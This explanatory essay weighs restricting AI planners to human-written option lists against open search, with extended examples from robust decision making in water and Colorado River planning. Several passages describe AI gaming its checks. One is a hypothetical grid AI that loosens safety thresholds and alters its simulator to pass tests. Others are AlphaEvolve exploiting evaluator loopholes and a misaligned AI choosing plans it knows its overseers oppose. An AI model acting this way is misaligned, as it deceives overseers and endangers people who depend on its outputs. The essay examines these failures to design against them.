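# Restricting AI planners to options written by people

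## What does it mean to let an AI choose only from options people have written?

A planner is anything that decides what to do by comparing possible courses of action, such as a chess program or a committee. Many designs for advanced AI use *open search*, in which the AI generates its own options and takes whichever scores best. Some AI safety researchers have suggested restricting the AI to an *option list*, a short list of options written by people. The AI may pick one of them but may not add to the list or edit it.

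The restriction is crude in a way, but human planners sometimes choose a similar one. For example, analysts using robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, test a handful of written strategies against many simulated futures instead of computing one best plan.

### The three parts of a planner

A planner of this kind needs a set of options, a prediction of what each option would lead to, and a score that ranks the predicted results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write these parts as a set of policies $\Pi$, an environment $\rho$ that gives the probability of each outcome $o$ under each policy $\pi$, and a reward $\hat{r}$ for each outcome. The planner then picks the policy with the highest expected reward:

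$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\, \hat{r}(o)$$

The option list changes one symbol in this formula, replacing $\Pi$, which may contain every plan the AI could think of, with a set of a few options. The AI can still use all its power to predict what each option would do, and run ten thousand simulations of each if that helps. The score is also unchanged, including any faults it had.

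Suppose a regional water agency has to commit to a strategy for the next thirty years. Its engineers have written six: build a desalination plant, recycle wastewater, raise an existing dam, store surplus water underground, pay farmers to leave fields fallow in dry years, or cut demand through prices and leak repair. An AI restricted to these six predicts how each would fare, scores the results and picks one. Without that restriction, it could choose any plan, with any mix of projects in any order and any contract terms. Even if a plan were just one choice out of ten in each of the thirty years, there would be $10^{30}$ possible plans.

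Real agencies work from lists about this long. In a climate change study they began in 2015, the Bureau of Reclamation and City of San Diego (2023) simulated San Diego's regional water system under six portfolios of measures. The website Uncertain Futures describes how RAND researchers and the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, in Southern California, similarly tested the agency's 2005 plan and nine other strategies. The proposal adds an AI that makes the final choice.

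An option here means a whole plan, not a single step. AI systems that use software tools already choose from menus. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) points out that such a system picks at each step from the tools it is shown, not from all possible actions, and that a different menu can change its success rate a great deal even when the model and the task stay the same. Designers can therefore adjust the set of options separately from the model. But choosing a tool settles only one step, and an AI that picked one of six *actions* every month for thirty years could assemble $6^{360}$ different plans, which is in practice open search again. The water agency's list is short because each entry settles the full thirty years, including any rules for what to do if the climate turns out drier than expected.

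### Why open search worries people

Nobody knows how to write down everything that matters about a water supply, so any score is a proxy. Suppose the agency gives high scores to plans that cost households little and rarely leave customers with less water than they ordered. This works well for comparing a dam with a desalination plant. But a plan that made ordering water ruinously difficult for farms and small towns would also have almost no shortage days, because hardly anyone would order. None of the engineers would propose this, since they know what the count of shortage days is meant to measure.

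The problem is *over-optimisation*, which means selecting so hard for a high score that the result is worse by the standard the score stands in for. An option can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because its score is mistakenly high. Among six ordinary plans, the errors are probably modest, and the plan with the best score is probably one of the better plans. But if one plan in a million exploits a serious fault in the score, a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand of them. These will tend to take the top places in the ranking, because exploiting a fault can raise a score more than good engineering can.

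A fault in the prediction has the same effect. If the agency's simulator wrongly shows an underground basin refilling at the same rate no matter how fast the wells empty it, the engineers' storage strategy scores slightly too high, but an open search finds the plan that pumps the basin dry. Restricting the planner to the option list repairs neither fault, but it makes it unlikely that any of the options was designed to exploit them.

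Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. The designers could forbid both changes once they had thought of them, but there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. I think option lists appeal to their supporters mostly because people only have to write some acceptable plans instead of foreseeing the bad ones.

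Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed score over outcomes does worse than one acting at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe in their model because it takes competence to do serious damage. The assumptions are strong (the AI can infer nothing from the value of one outcome about the value of others, or at best only about those in the same cluster), so the proof is better evidence that the failure is possible than that it is likely. They also show that an AI under the right amount of restraint can beat random behaviour, but they restrain it by pulling it towards default behaviour, not by limiting it to a list of options.

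*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained AI systems harder and harder to score well on a learned model of human preferences. The score from that model kept rising, while performance by the true standard peaked and then fell. The true standard was a fixed model standing in for human judges, so the experiment shows the pattern in a synthetic setting.

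Open search in mathematics has improved on known solutions, but it has also exploited flaws in how solutions are scored. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of computer programs, has a language model write variants of the better ones, and scores each variant with a fixed evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. It also exploited loopholes, for example where the evaluator checked that a function was positive only at separate points instead of everywhere. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports the same trouble in algebraic geometry. AlphaEvolve was meant to find a function that measures progress through a procedure, but in early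 runs it produced functions that relied on a count of objects created so far, which tracks how long the procedure has run.

Mathematicians can catch this kind of problem, fix the evaluator and run the search again, but a water agency may need twenty years to discover a flaw in its score.

### Who writes and who picks

Writing the options and picking one are separate jobs, and either people or an AI can do each. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse of a human-written option list, with an AI setting the options and a person picking. They had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires, in which an AI narrowed down which burning tiles a player could act on and the player chose among those. Players with this help did about 30% better than players on their own, and over 2% better than the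 AI alone.

| | People pick | An AI picks |
|---|---|---|
| People write the options | Ordinary planning: the agency's board votes on its engineers' six strategies | The option list: an AI picks one of the six strategies |
| An AI writes the options | Decision support: the wildfire game | Open search: AlphaEvolve |

The proposal to restrict AI planners belongs in the upper right cell, where people write the options and an AI picks one. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe ten levels of automation for work such as air traffic control. For each level, they record whether a human, a computer or both generate the options and select among them. No level has a human alone generating the options and a computer alone selecting. The closest is level 8, where the human and computer generate options together and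 the computer selects. Perhaps the combination seemed pointless for operators who have seconds to act, since thinking up options is the slow part.

Their experiment suggests that devising strategies and selecting among them are worth treating separately. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. They cleared fewer boxes when they devised strategies with the computer than when they devised them alone, but it made no significant difference whether the student or the computer selected the strategy. The experiment measured speed in a simple game, so it has no direct implications for safety.

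### Armstrong's proposal and the replies to it

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early statement of the idea in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015). He was revising an earlier design for a "reduced impact" AI, one that should affect the world as little as possible beyond giving its answer. The earlier design used a whole brain emulation (WBE), a hypothetical software copy of a human brain, only to guarantee that something other than the AI could credibly have produced the AI's answer.

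Armstrong had realised that much simpler things could do this. If the question is which of a thousand stocks will rise most over the coming year, a program that picks stocks at random is enough. Whatever the AI answers, the program had a 1/1000 chance of giving the same answer. A later addition to the post extends the idea to questions that have no ready-made answers. Online users submit answers and the AI selects the best one. If the AI is off, one of the submitted answers, chosen at random, is used instead.

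The random draw gives a baseline against which to measure the AI. Without the AI, each of the water agency's six strategies has a one in six chance of being selected, and the AI can only shift those odds. The draw also means that every entry on the list needs to be acceptable, since any of them might be selected. Water engineers can probably meet that standard, but the post includes no step for screening submissions from anonymous internet users, who may not.

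In a comment, the researcher Ryan Carey called this a "multiple choice AI" and considered it the most obvious way to avoid behaviour that no human would produce. Carey also suggested a variant in which the AI first searches all possible solutions, then picks the human proposal closest to what it found. This differs from picking the highest-scoring human proposal. If the search finds a plan that exploits a flaw in the score, the AI will pick the human proposal most like that plan, which may not be a good one.

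Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong that there were more direct ways to get the same protection. His alternative sets aside 4% of cases for testing. In 1% of cases nobody runs the AI, and in another 1% the AI runs but its output goes straight into the shredder. The AI incurs a penalty if a hypothetical observer could tell these apart, because then it must be having side effects. In the other 2% an evaluator sees either the AI's output or a human's, and the AI incurs a penalty if the evaluator can tell which it is. People use the AI's output as intended in the remaining 96%. One advantage, Christiano wrote, is that nobody has to "restrict your attention to what are essentially multiple-choice questions". According to Carey's comment, Christiano expected a fuller combination of imitation and optimisation, of the kind that Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*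 explores, to work better than the list.

Both sides wanted answers that a person might have given. When the AI chooses from a list, anyone can check the record to confirm that a person wrote the answer. Imitation lets the AI write a report or design a pipeline, which no list of reasonable length could cover, but the assurance is only as good as the evaluator's ability to spot a fake.

### Two different hopes

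Supporters of the option list may hope either that it will limit the errors of a well-meaning AI or that it will limit what an AI with aims of its own can do.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly distinguish mistakes from misalignment. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its output will cause harm the developer did not intend. Their example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving a confident answer that it knows is false but that survives human scrutiny. They recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing and gradual deployment, and for misalignment they add a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider,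 with monitoring and limits on access.

If the AI is trying to serve the water agency, the list protects against bizarre plans with inflated scores, and one poor strategy among the six does little harm as long as the AI predicts well enough to rank it low. If the AI has other aims, it may pick the poor strategy *because* it is poor for the agency, so all six have to be tolerable. The agency also has to make sure that the AI can influence the world only through its choice among the six. The hope that a list can limit the harm from an AI with other aims lies behind the low-bandwidth oracle, a proposed AI that answers questions only by picking from a short list of permitted answers.

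Over-optimisation can be either a mistake or misalignment. If an AI pumps the basin dry because it trusts a faulty simulator, it has made a mistake. If it knows the agency would object but chooses the plan anyway because the plan scores well, it is misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, even though its only aim is the one the agency gave it.

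## How do planners facing deep uncertainty use a short list of strategies?

Every water agency works with a simulator that is inaccurate in some way. Nobody knows how much rain will fall over the next thirty years or how fast towns will grow, and hydrologists disagree about which climate models to trust. Planners use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the world or the probabilities to put into it.

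Planners usually agree on a forecast and then work out the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that under deep uncertainty this tends to produce either gridlock, because people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts instead start with a few plans and look for the conditions under which each one fails.

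Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were working separately at RAND, one on climate change and the other on Eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was trying to work out how an imperfect computer model can still inform a decision.

### From framing to revision

People first sort the problem into uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures, usually in workshops. For the water agency, the uncertainties are things it cannot control, such as rainfall, population growth and the price of energy. The levers are things it can build, buy or charge for. The simulator represents the relationships by calculating what each combination of levers and uncertainties would lead to. The measures are the results people care about, such as cost and days of shortage.

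People then propose candidate strategies, often starting with the agency's existing plan. Some analysts start with a range of simple strategies instead, and some use optimisation software to suggest a few.

Next, the computer runs every strategy in every future. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain quantities, for example 12% less rain, 1% annual growth and energy at twice today's price. Analysts choose futures for variety, with no claim about how likely each one is, so a strategy that fails in 30% of them does not necessarily have a 30% chance of failing.

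The analysts look for what the failures have in common, and the group revises the list to address them. Often the group makes a strategy *adaptive* by adding something to monitor and a rule for responding to it. The water agency might raise its dam now, check the groundwater every five years, and start building a recycling plant if the level falls below a set depth. The analysts then run the new strategies through the simulator, and the process repeats until people settle on one.

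Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006), in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, applied these steps to the much larger problem of which pollution controls to adopt in the near term so that both the economy and the environment do well throughout the twenty-first century. They generated candidate strategies, found the clusters of futures in which those candidates do badly, and weighed the trade-offs in hedging against them. The strategies they identified were adaptive. The clusters also serve as scenarios, because people can easily turn a few shared conditions into a story to discuss.

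### Regret

To compare strategies across futures, analysts often use *regret*, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy considered would have done there. If $c_{ij}$ is the cost of strategy $i$ in future $j$, its regret is

$$r_{ij} = c_{ij} - \min_k c_{kj}$$

The table below shows made-up costs for four of the water agency's strategies, in billions of dollars over thirty years. The costs include the harm from shortages. Regret is in brackets.

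| Strategy | As expected | Much drier | Fast growth | Slow growth | Costly energy | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dam | 2.0 (0) | 5.5 (2.1) | 3.2 (0) | 1.9 (0.5) | 2.1 (0) | 2.1 |
| Desalination | 3.2 (1.2) | 3.4 (0) | 3.5 (0.3) | 3.1 (1.7) | 4.6 (2.5) | 2.5 |
| Recycling | 2.4 (0.4) | 3.6 (0.2) | 3.3 (0.1) | 2.3 (0.9) | 2.9 (0.8) | 0.9 |
| Cut demand | 2.2 (0.2) | 4.4 (1.0) | 4.5 (1.3) | 1.4 (0) | 2.2 (0.1) | 1.3 |

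Raising the dam is the cheapest strategy in the expected future and in two of the others. But if the climate turns out much drier, the larger reservoir never fills, and the agency ends up $2.1 billion worse off than it would have been with desalination. Recycling is not the cheapest strategy in any of the five futures, but it is never more than $0.9 billion worse than the cheapest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is recycling.

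Planners can also use the same numbers to work out what someone would have to believe to prefer the dam. If the other four futures are equally likely, the dam has a lower expected cost than recycling only when the chance of the much drier future is below about 18%. People who cannot agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 18%.

Savage's rule gives a lot of weight to the worst case, so RDM analysts more often count the futures in which a strategy does well enough. Choosing a strategy this way is called robust satisficing, and some philosophers defend it as more than a shortcut. The count can depend heavily on the threshold people choose. If "well enough" means costing no more than $3.7 billion, only recycling succeeds in all five futures. If the limit is $3.5 billion, recycling fails in the much drier future and ties with the dam and desalination at four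 out of five.

A drawback of regret is that it depends on what else is on the list, so whoever writes the list can change the choice by adding an option that has no chance of being selected. Suppose the agency adds a fifth strategy, paying farmers to leave fields fallow, which costs $0.9 billion if growth is slow, $2.6 billion in the expected future or with costly energy, $5.5 billion with fast growth and $6.0 billion in the much drier future. Its worst regret is $2.6 billion, so Savage's rule would never select it. But its low cost in the slow-growth future raises recycling's regret there from $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion, while the worst regret for cutting demand stays at $1.3 billion, so the rule now selects cutting demand.

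Regret also fails to show when every strategy does badly. In a future so dry that every strategy costs about $9 billion, every strategy's regret is close to zero. Planners on the Colorado River face a similar problem. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. It therefore helps to check each strategy against a fixed standard as well as against the other strategies.

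### Finding the conditions that cause failure

A table with thousands of columns is too large to read, so analysts use an algorithm to describe the failures. Groves and Lempert (2007) did this for water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, by running a statistical analysis on the results of many simulations. The technique, now called *scenario discovery*, is meant to find a short description, such as "rainfall falls by at least a tenth", that fits most of the futures in which a strategy fails and few of those in which it succeeds.

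The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Suppose the water agency simulates its recycling strategy in 1,000 futures, and the strategy fails in 200. PRIM begins with a "box" that contains all 1,000. It tries shaving a thin slice off each edge of the box, such as the futures with the most rain or the slowest growth, and makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures inside. Then it repeats the process with the smaller box. It is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut has little effect on the result.

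Two measures describe how good a box is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all futures inside the box}}$$

At the start, coverage is 100% and density is 20%. After many cuts, the box might contain the 180 futures in which rainfall drops by at least 12% and households use at least 15% less water indoors, which leaves less wastewater to recycle. If 150 of these are failures, coverage is 75% and density is 83%. Further cuts might leave 90 futures, 85 of them failures, which raises density to 94% but lowers coverage to about 43%. The smaller box is a more reliable warning, but it misses more than half of the failures. The analysts have to decide which box is more useful, and they usually want to describe it with only two or three conditions.

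A dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States shows how useful a short description can be. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and wanted to know if it would save taxpayers money. As Lempert and colleagues describe, RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. Two of these best separated the futures in which the guarantee saved money from those in which it did not: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay for none of them, and had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

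### A water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan, which RAND helped to re-examine from 2007, is a fairly complete example of the method. The agency planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. RAND built a simulator and tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in six ways, including the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in meeting its targets. The agency counted the plan as failing in a future if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

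Scenario discovery showed that the plan failed only when three conditions occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that seeps into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

Lempert and colleagues compare the 2005 plan with six alternatives. The simplest kept the plan's near-term projects but added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This reduced the number of futures in which the plan failed from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which failed in 25 futures. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reviews and corrective action. In the simulation, the agency always notices the gap on schedule and acts on it, which real agencies may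 not do.

### The Colorado River in 2026

A larger case, decided this year, concerns the Colorado River, which about 40 million people depend on. The rules for operating its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. In January the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, published a draft analysis of five strategies that could replace those rules.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the method, decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060. For each strategy, they calculated the percentage of futures in which it met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, 10 feet above the minimum level for generating power, in every month. Specialists helped set the goals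 for subjects outside the bureau's expertise. The draft contains over 100 such analyses, on subjects from water deliveries to fish.

The bureau then used PRIM to find what kind of drought would make each strategy fail. It tested 15 ways of summarising river flow, such as the driest single year or the driest decade. For each one, the analysts set a threshold so that about 90% of the futures on the "safe" side really were safe, and they kept whichever summary best predicted failure. They used only one summary at a time to keep the results easy to understand.

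The Supply Driven strategy grew out of talks among the seven states that share the river. One finding was that Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet under this strategy if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year for a decade. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The driest decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. So the strategy would probably fail if that decade repeated itself, and people can understand this without agreeing on any forecast.

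It also suggests a way to revise the strategy. In a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, the water researcher Brad Udall said the strategy's maximum cut in deliveries, 2.1 million acre-feet, was too small. With a maximum of 3 or 4 million, he said, it would perform much like two better strategies on the list.

Many people contributed to the short draft list. The bureau ran a website where anyone could design a strategy and test it in thousands of futures. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies, some of which shaped the options in the draft. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), the upstream and downstream states each submitted plans, but the bureau rejected both as inadequate for running the two reservoirs together.

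The states never agreed. In its final analysis in July, the bureau added a sixth strategy and preferred it to the other five. It is a ten-year framework that sets outer limits, such as cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet to the downstream states, and leaves the operating rules to be written about every two years. The bureau chose it mainly for its flexibility while the states remained divided, but also reported that a modelled version was more robust than previous operations. The Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework on August 21, along with rules for 2027 and 2028.

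RDM's developers hope it will help people with different expectations agree, and Lempert and colleagues report that it did in the Inland Empire. On the Colorado River, it gave everyone a common set of tests, but not enough to settle who should give up water. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) describes a year of new lawsuits and failed negotiations between the states.

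### Using AI to look for failures

Lempert and Popper describe a division of labour in which people propose strategies, the computer finds futures in which those strategies may do badly, and people revise them. For example, an early RDM study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared four strategies (carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both, and neither) in 1,611 futures and concluded that using both was probably the most robust. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the most successful ones so far, to search for plausible futures that would contradict this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

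Searching for bad futures is a much safer use of optimisation than searching for plans. An open search for plans may exploit a fault in the simulator, and the agency may end up building the result. In a search for bad futures, the same fault produces a false alarm, which engineers can examine and trace to the simulator. False alarms still waste time and may persuade people to drop a good strategy. A search that finds no bad futures is also weaker evidence for a strategy than it may seem, because it covers only the futures that the simulator can represent.

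Language models could in principle help with that limitation by suggesting kinds of problems that nobody put into the simulator, but the evidence so far is thin. *A faster way to build scenarios that yield strategic insight* describes a streamlined form of scenario planning for large organisations, in which managers use generative AI to assess scenarios and create new ones. In the cases it covers, they used AI tools to research factors that might challenge or support the organisation's assumptions, and to write up the scenarios, usually as stories told by someone living in the future. The reported benefit is getting useful insights sooner.

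Speed is helpful, but it is different from finding failures that people and simulators would miss. A story about a future also has no coverage or density to check. To find out whether language models are good at stress-testing a plan, researchers could ask one for difficult futures, run those futures through a simulator, and compare the failures with those from an equal number of futures chosen at random. This would only test the model on weak points that the simulator can represent, so engineers would have to judge its other suggestions themselves.

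### Who makes the choice

The proposal to restrict AI planners keeps the short list but lets the AI make the final choice. In RDM, people make that choice, and in both water cases they used this freedom.

One of the Inland Empire agency's alternatives added every near-term improvement under consideration and removed almost all of the failures. The agency chose the plan with 25 failures instead, because the more ambitious plan would have been harder to carry out. It had no good figures for this difficulty and only ranked the plans from easiest to hardest. An AI that scored the same plans by number of failures would have picked the ambitious one. Adding difficulty to the score would have required the figures that the agency lacked.

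On the Colorado River, people chose a strategy that was not among the five on the January list. An AI restricted to that list could not have done so. The framework they adopted would also be a poor option to give an AI, because it leaves so much undecided. It allows annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet and expects new operating rules about five times in ten years. If the AI also made those later decisions, it would regain much of the freedom that the list was meant to take away. People can accept such an open-ended option because they will make the later decisions themselves.

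People can do all the earlier steps of RDM first and give the AI a list that has already survived the stress tests. They would also have to choose the rule for picking a winner in advance, and the water agency's table shows that this choice can change which strategy wins. The dam wins on expected conditions, recycling wins on worst-case regret, and cutting demand has the lowest cost in any single future. RDM analysts can look at several rules and discuss why they give different answers, whereas an AI that chooses by score needs one rule or a fixed way of combining them.

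Planners who use stress tests also assume that whoever chooses the strategy wants the plan to succeed. If the AI might have other aims, the largest regret in the table matters more than the smallest worst-case regret. For the four original strategies, the largest regret is $2.5 billion, for desalination when energy is costly. If the simulator is accurate, that is the most the agency could lose in these five futures compared with the best strategy on its list, even if the AI deliberately chose the worst one.

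## Is a short list more than a makeshift for limited computing?

Planners and theorists have given several reasons for keeping lists short besides the slowness of people and computers, and some of them would still apply to a planner far more capable than any analyst. If slowness were the only reason, an AI that can compare a billion plans would have little reason to consider only six.

### The cost of searching

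The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected to the standard theory's assumption that a rational chooser knows every option, can work out what each would lead to, and can rank all the results. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated decision.

Simon suggested that people simplify in two ways. They consider only some of the available options, and they sort results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them all. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this *satisficing*, and it can save a lot of work. In chess, eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ lines of play. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one in two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

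This reason for a short list weakens as computers improve. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon expected the recommendations of decision theory to change as computers became more powerful. An open search doesn't need to check all $10^{30}$ of the water agency's possible plans, which no computer could do, just as AlphaEvolve finds good programs without trying every one.

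Choosers in Simon's theory can also add options. If nothing they have considered is good enough, they either lower their standards or look further. Simon gave some friends and students a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the given options and tried to invent safer ones. His theory explains why a planner might stop after considering a few options, but it gives no reason to forbid the planner from adding more.

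### Models that leave things out

Leonard Savage, who proposed the rule of smallest worst-case regret, discussed a different limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). At its logical extreme, a person following his theory would make a single choice among plans for their whole life that cover every contingency. Since nobody can plan even a picnic this way, people isolate a "small world", a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions, and choose the best act within it. Savage found it hard to say how they justify which distinctions they ignore.

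Simon gives an example from his own work on how much a company should produce and keep in stock when demand is uncertain. He and his colleagues assumed that all the relevant costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute and meant that the company needed to know only its expected sales, not how much sales might vary. The rule was optimal for the simplified company but at best satisfactory for the real one.

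Models of larger problems tend to leave more out. Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) quotes Charles Hitch of RAND, who thought a simple model could reflect most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an "almost trivial" share of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

A model with gaps can still be useful for comparing six sensible strategies, because the engineers who wrote them also used knowledge that isn't in the model. An open search can't use that knowledge unless somebody builds it in.

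A far more capable AI would have much better models, so the agency should have somewhat less reason to distrust its predictions. Distrust of the score is harder to remove. The AI might predict exactly what would happen to every farm and still choose the plan with the fewest shortage days, because the agency told it to score plans by that count. If the AI could also learn what people want and correct the score, this reason for a list would weaken too, but the agency would need good evidence that it could do so before lifting the restriction.

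### Policies close to present practice

Officials mostly compare a short list of policies that differ slightly from the current one. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist at Yale, argued in his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* that this was often more sensible than attempting a full analysis.

Lindblom's argument is partly about people's limited capacity. He points out that the United States federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings to many thousands more, so officials never made most of the important comparisons. An AI could read all of those pages in an afternoon.

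The rest of the argument concerns values. People disagree about what a policy is for, and they often discover their own priorities only when they compare specific policies. Few people can say how much inflation they would accept for lower unemployment, but they can choose between two policies that offer different amounts of each. People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on aims. A farmer and an environmentalist on the water agency's board would probably never agree on how to weight farming and rivers in a score, but both might support underground storage, the farmer because it helps irrigation in dry years and the environmentalist because it avoids a higher dam.

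More computing does not settle disagreements like this, so this reason still holds. However, it is mainly a reason for *people* to choose among a few specific policies. An AI that ranks options by score needs the weights set in advance, which Lindblom wanted to avoid. A list helps with only part of the problem, because the board may be able to agree that all six strategies are tolerable without agreeing on which is best.

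The benefits of staying close to present practice also depend on which options are listed, so a short list of radical options would have few of those benefits. Lindblom's officials expect to choose again soon and correct their mistakes, and they rely on other people to notice what they missed. In his example, a president expands the highways without considering toll roads or church attendance. Representatives of the toll roads speak up in Congress, and years later churchmen respond to the number of people out driving on Sundays. The water agency can adjust its prices every year, but it cannot easily undo a desalination plant.

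Bendor (2015) finds in *Incrementalism* that the evidence has grown stronger since 1959 for Lindblom's criticisms of full analysis, both about people's limited capacity and about the effects of conflicting preferences. Lindblom's method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main parts are thriving separately in fields such as computer science.

### Options that people can debate

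An agency that publishes six strategies can ask farmers, residents and hydrologists what is wrong with each, which it could not do with a billion. The Colorado River draft had five strategies, few enough for an outside researcher to point to the maximum cut in deliveries as the weak part of one.

People can read and discuss only a limited number of plans, so this reason for a short list does not weaken as AI improves. An AI could search a billion plans and publish the best six for debate, which would be better than no debate. But a search for high scores favours plans with faults that the score misses, and people may miss those faults too. When engineers write the options, someone can also explain why each one is on the list and take responsibility for it.

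This kind of accountability has gaps. Debate about the list does not cover the AI's final choice, and the people who write the list discard many ideas before any hearing.

### Robust satisficing

Analysts who use RDM often simplify how they compare options as well as the options themselves, judging each strategy by the number of futures in which it does well enough. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether this rule, called robust satisficing, is a sound norm for choosing long-term policies.

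Mogensen and Thorstad argue that Simon's reasons for satisficing do not carry over to robust decision making (RDM). Simon's house seller considers offers one at a time and saves effort by stopping at the first good one, whereas RDM analysts compare all the candidate strategies side by side. Supporters of the satisficing norm also cannot point to a record of success, because the method is only a few decades old and long-term policies take longer than that to show their effects. They therefore think the norm's appeal has to rest mostly on intuitions about how to choose under deep uncertainty. If so, the norm would apply even to a planner with unlimited computing power, as long as it was still deeply uncertain.

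The main intuition is that relying on one best guess about the probabilities is risky, because the best plan according to that guess could be catastrophic according to other estimates that the evidence does not rule out. This worry applies to the philosopher John Broome's recommendation that climate policymakers estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value.

To deal with this, philosophers often represent a person's uncertainty as a set of probability functions. They compare this set to a committee in which each member has their own odds for every event. Mogensen and Thorstad object that many of the usual rules let one or two members decide. The "Liberal" rule permits any plan that is best by at least one member's odds. Another rule ranks each plan by the lowest expected value that any member gives it, so only the most pessimistic member counts. Requiring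 every member to agree is too strict, because it may rule out every plan. Mogensen and Thorstad would prefer a rule that reflects how much of the committee supports a plan.

### Does counting bring probabilities back?

"How much of the committee" requires some measure of size, and this looks a lot like a probability that each member is right. That would be awkward, because Savage argued that probabilities about probabilities reduce to a single probability. Suppose the water agency gives equal weight to two members, one who puts the chance of a much drier climate at 10% and one who puts it at 40%. Then its overall probability is

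$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.25$$

The agency could now maximise expected value without needing a separate norm of robustness. With the costs given earlier, and the other four futures equally likely, it would prefer recycling to the dam, because 25% is above the 18% at which the two strategies break even.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on behalf of robust satisficing. If the evidence is vague, the right response may be to adopt a whole spread of odds, with no single set being correct. The measure is then the share of those sets of odds that support a plan, not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM analysts often call the odds "unknown", which suggests that there are correct odds to know.

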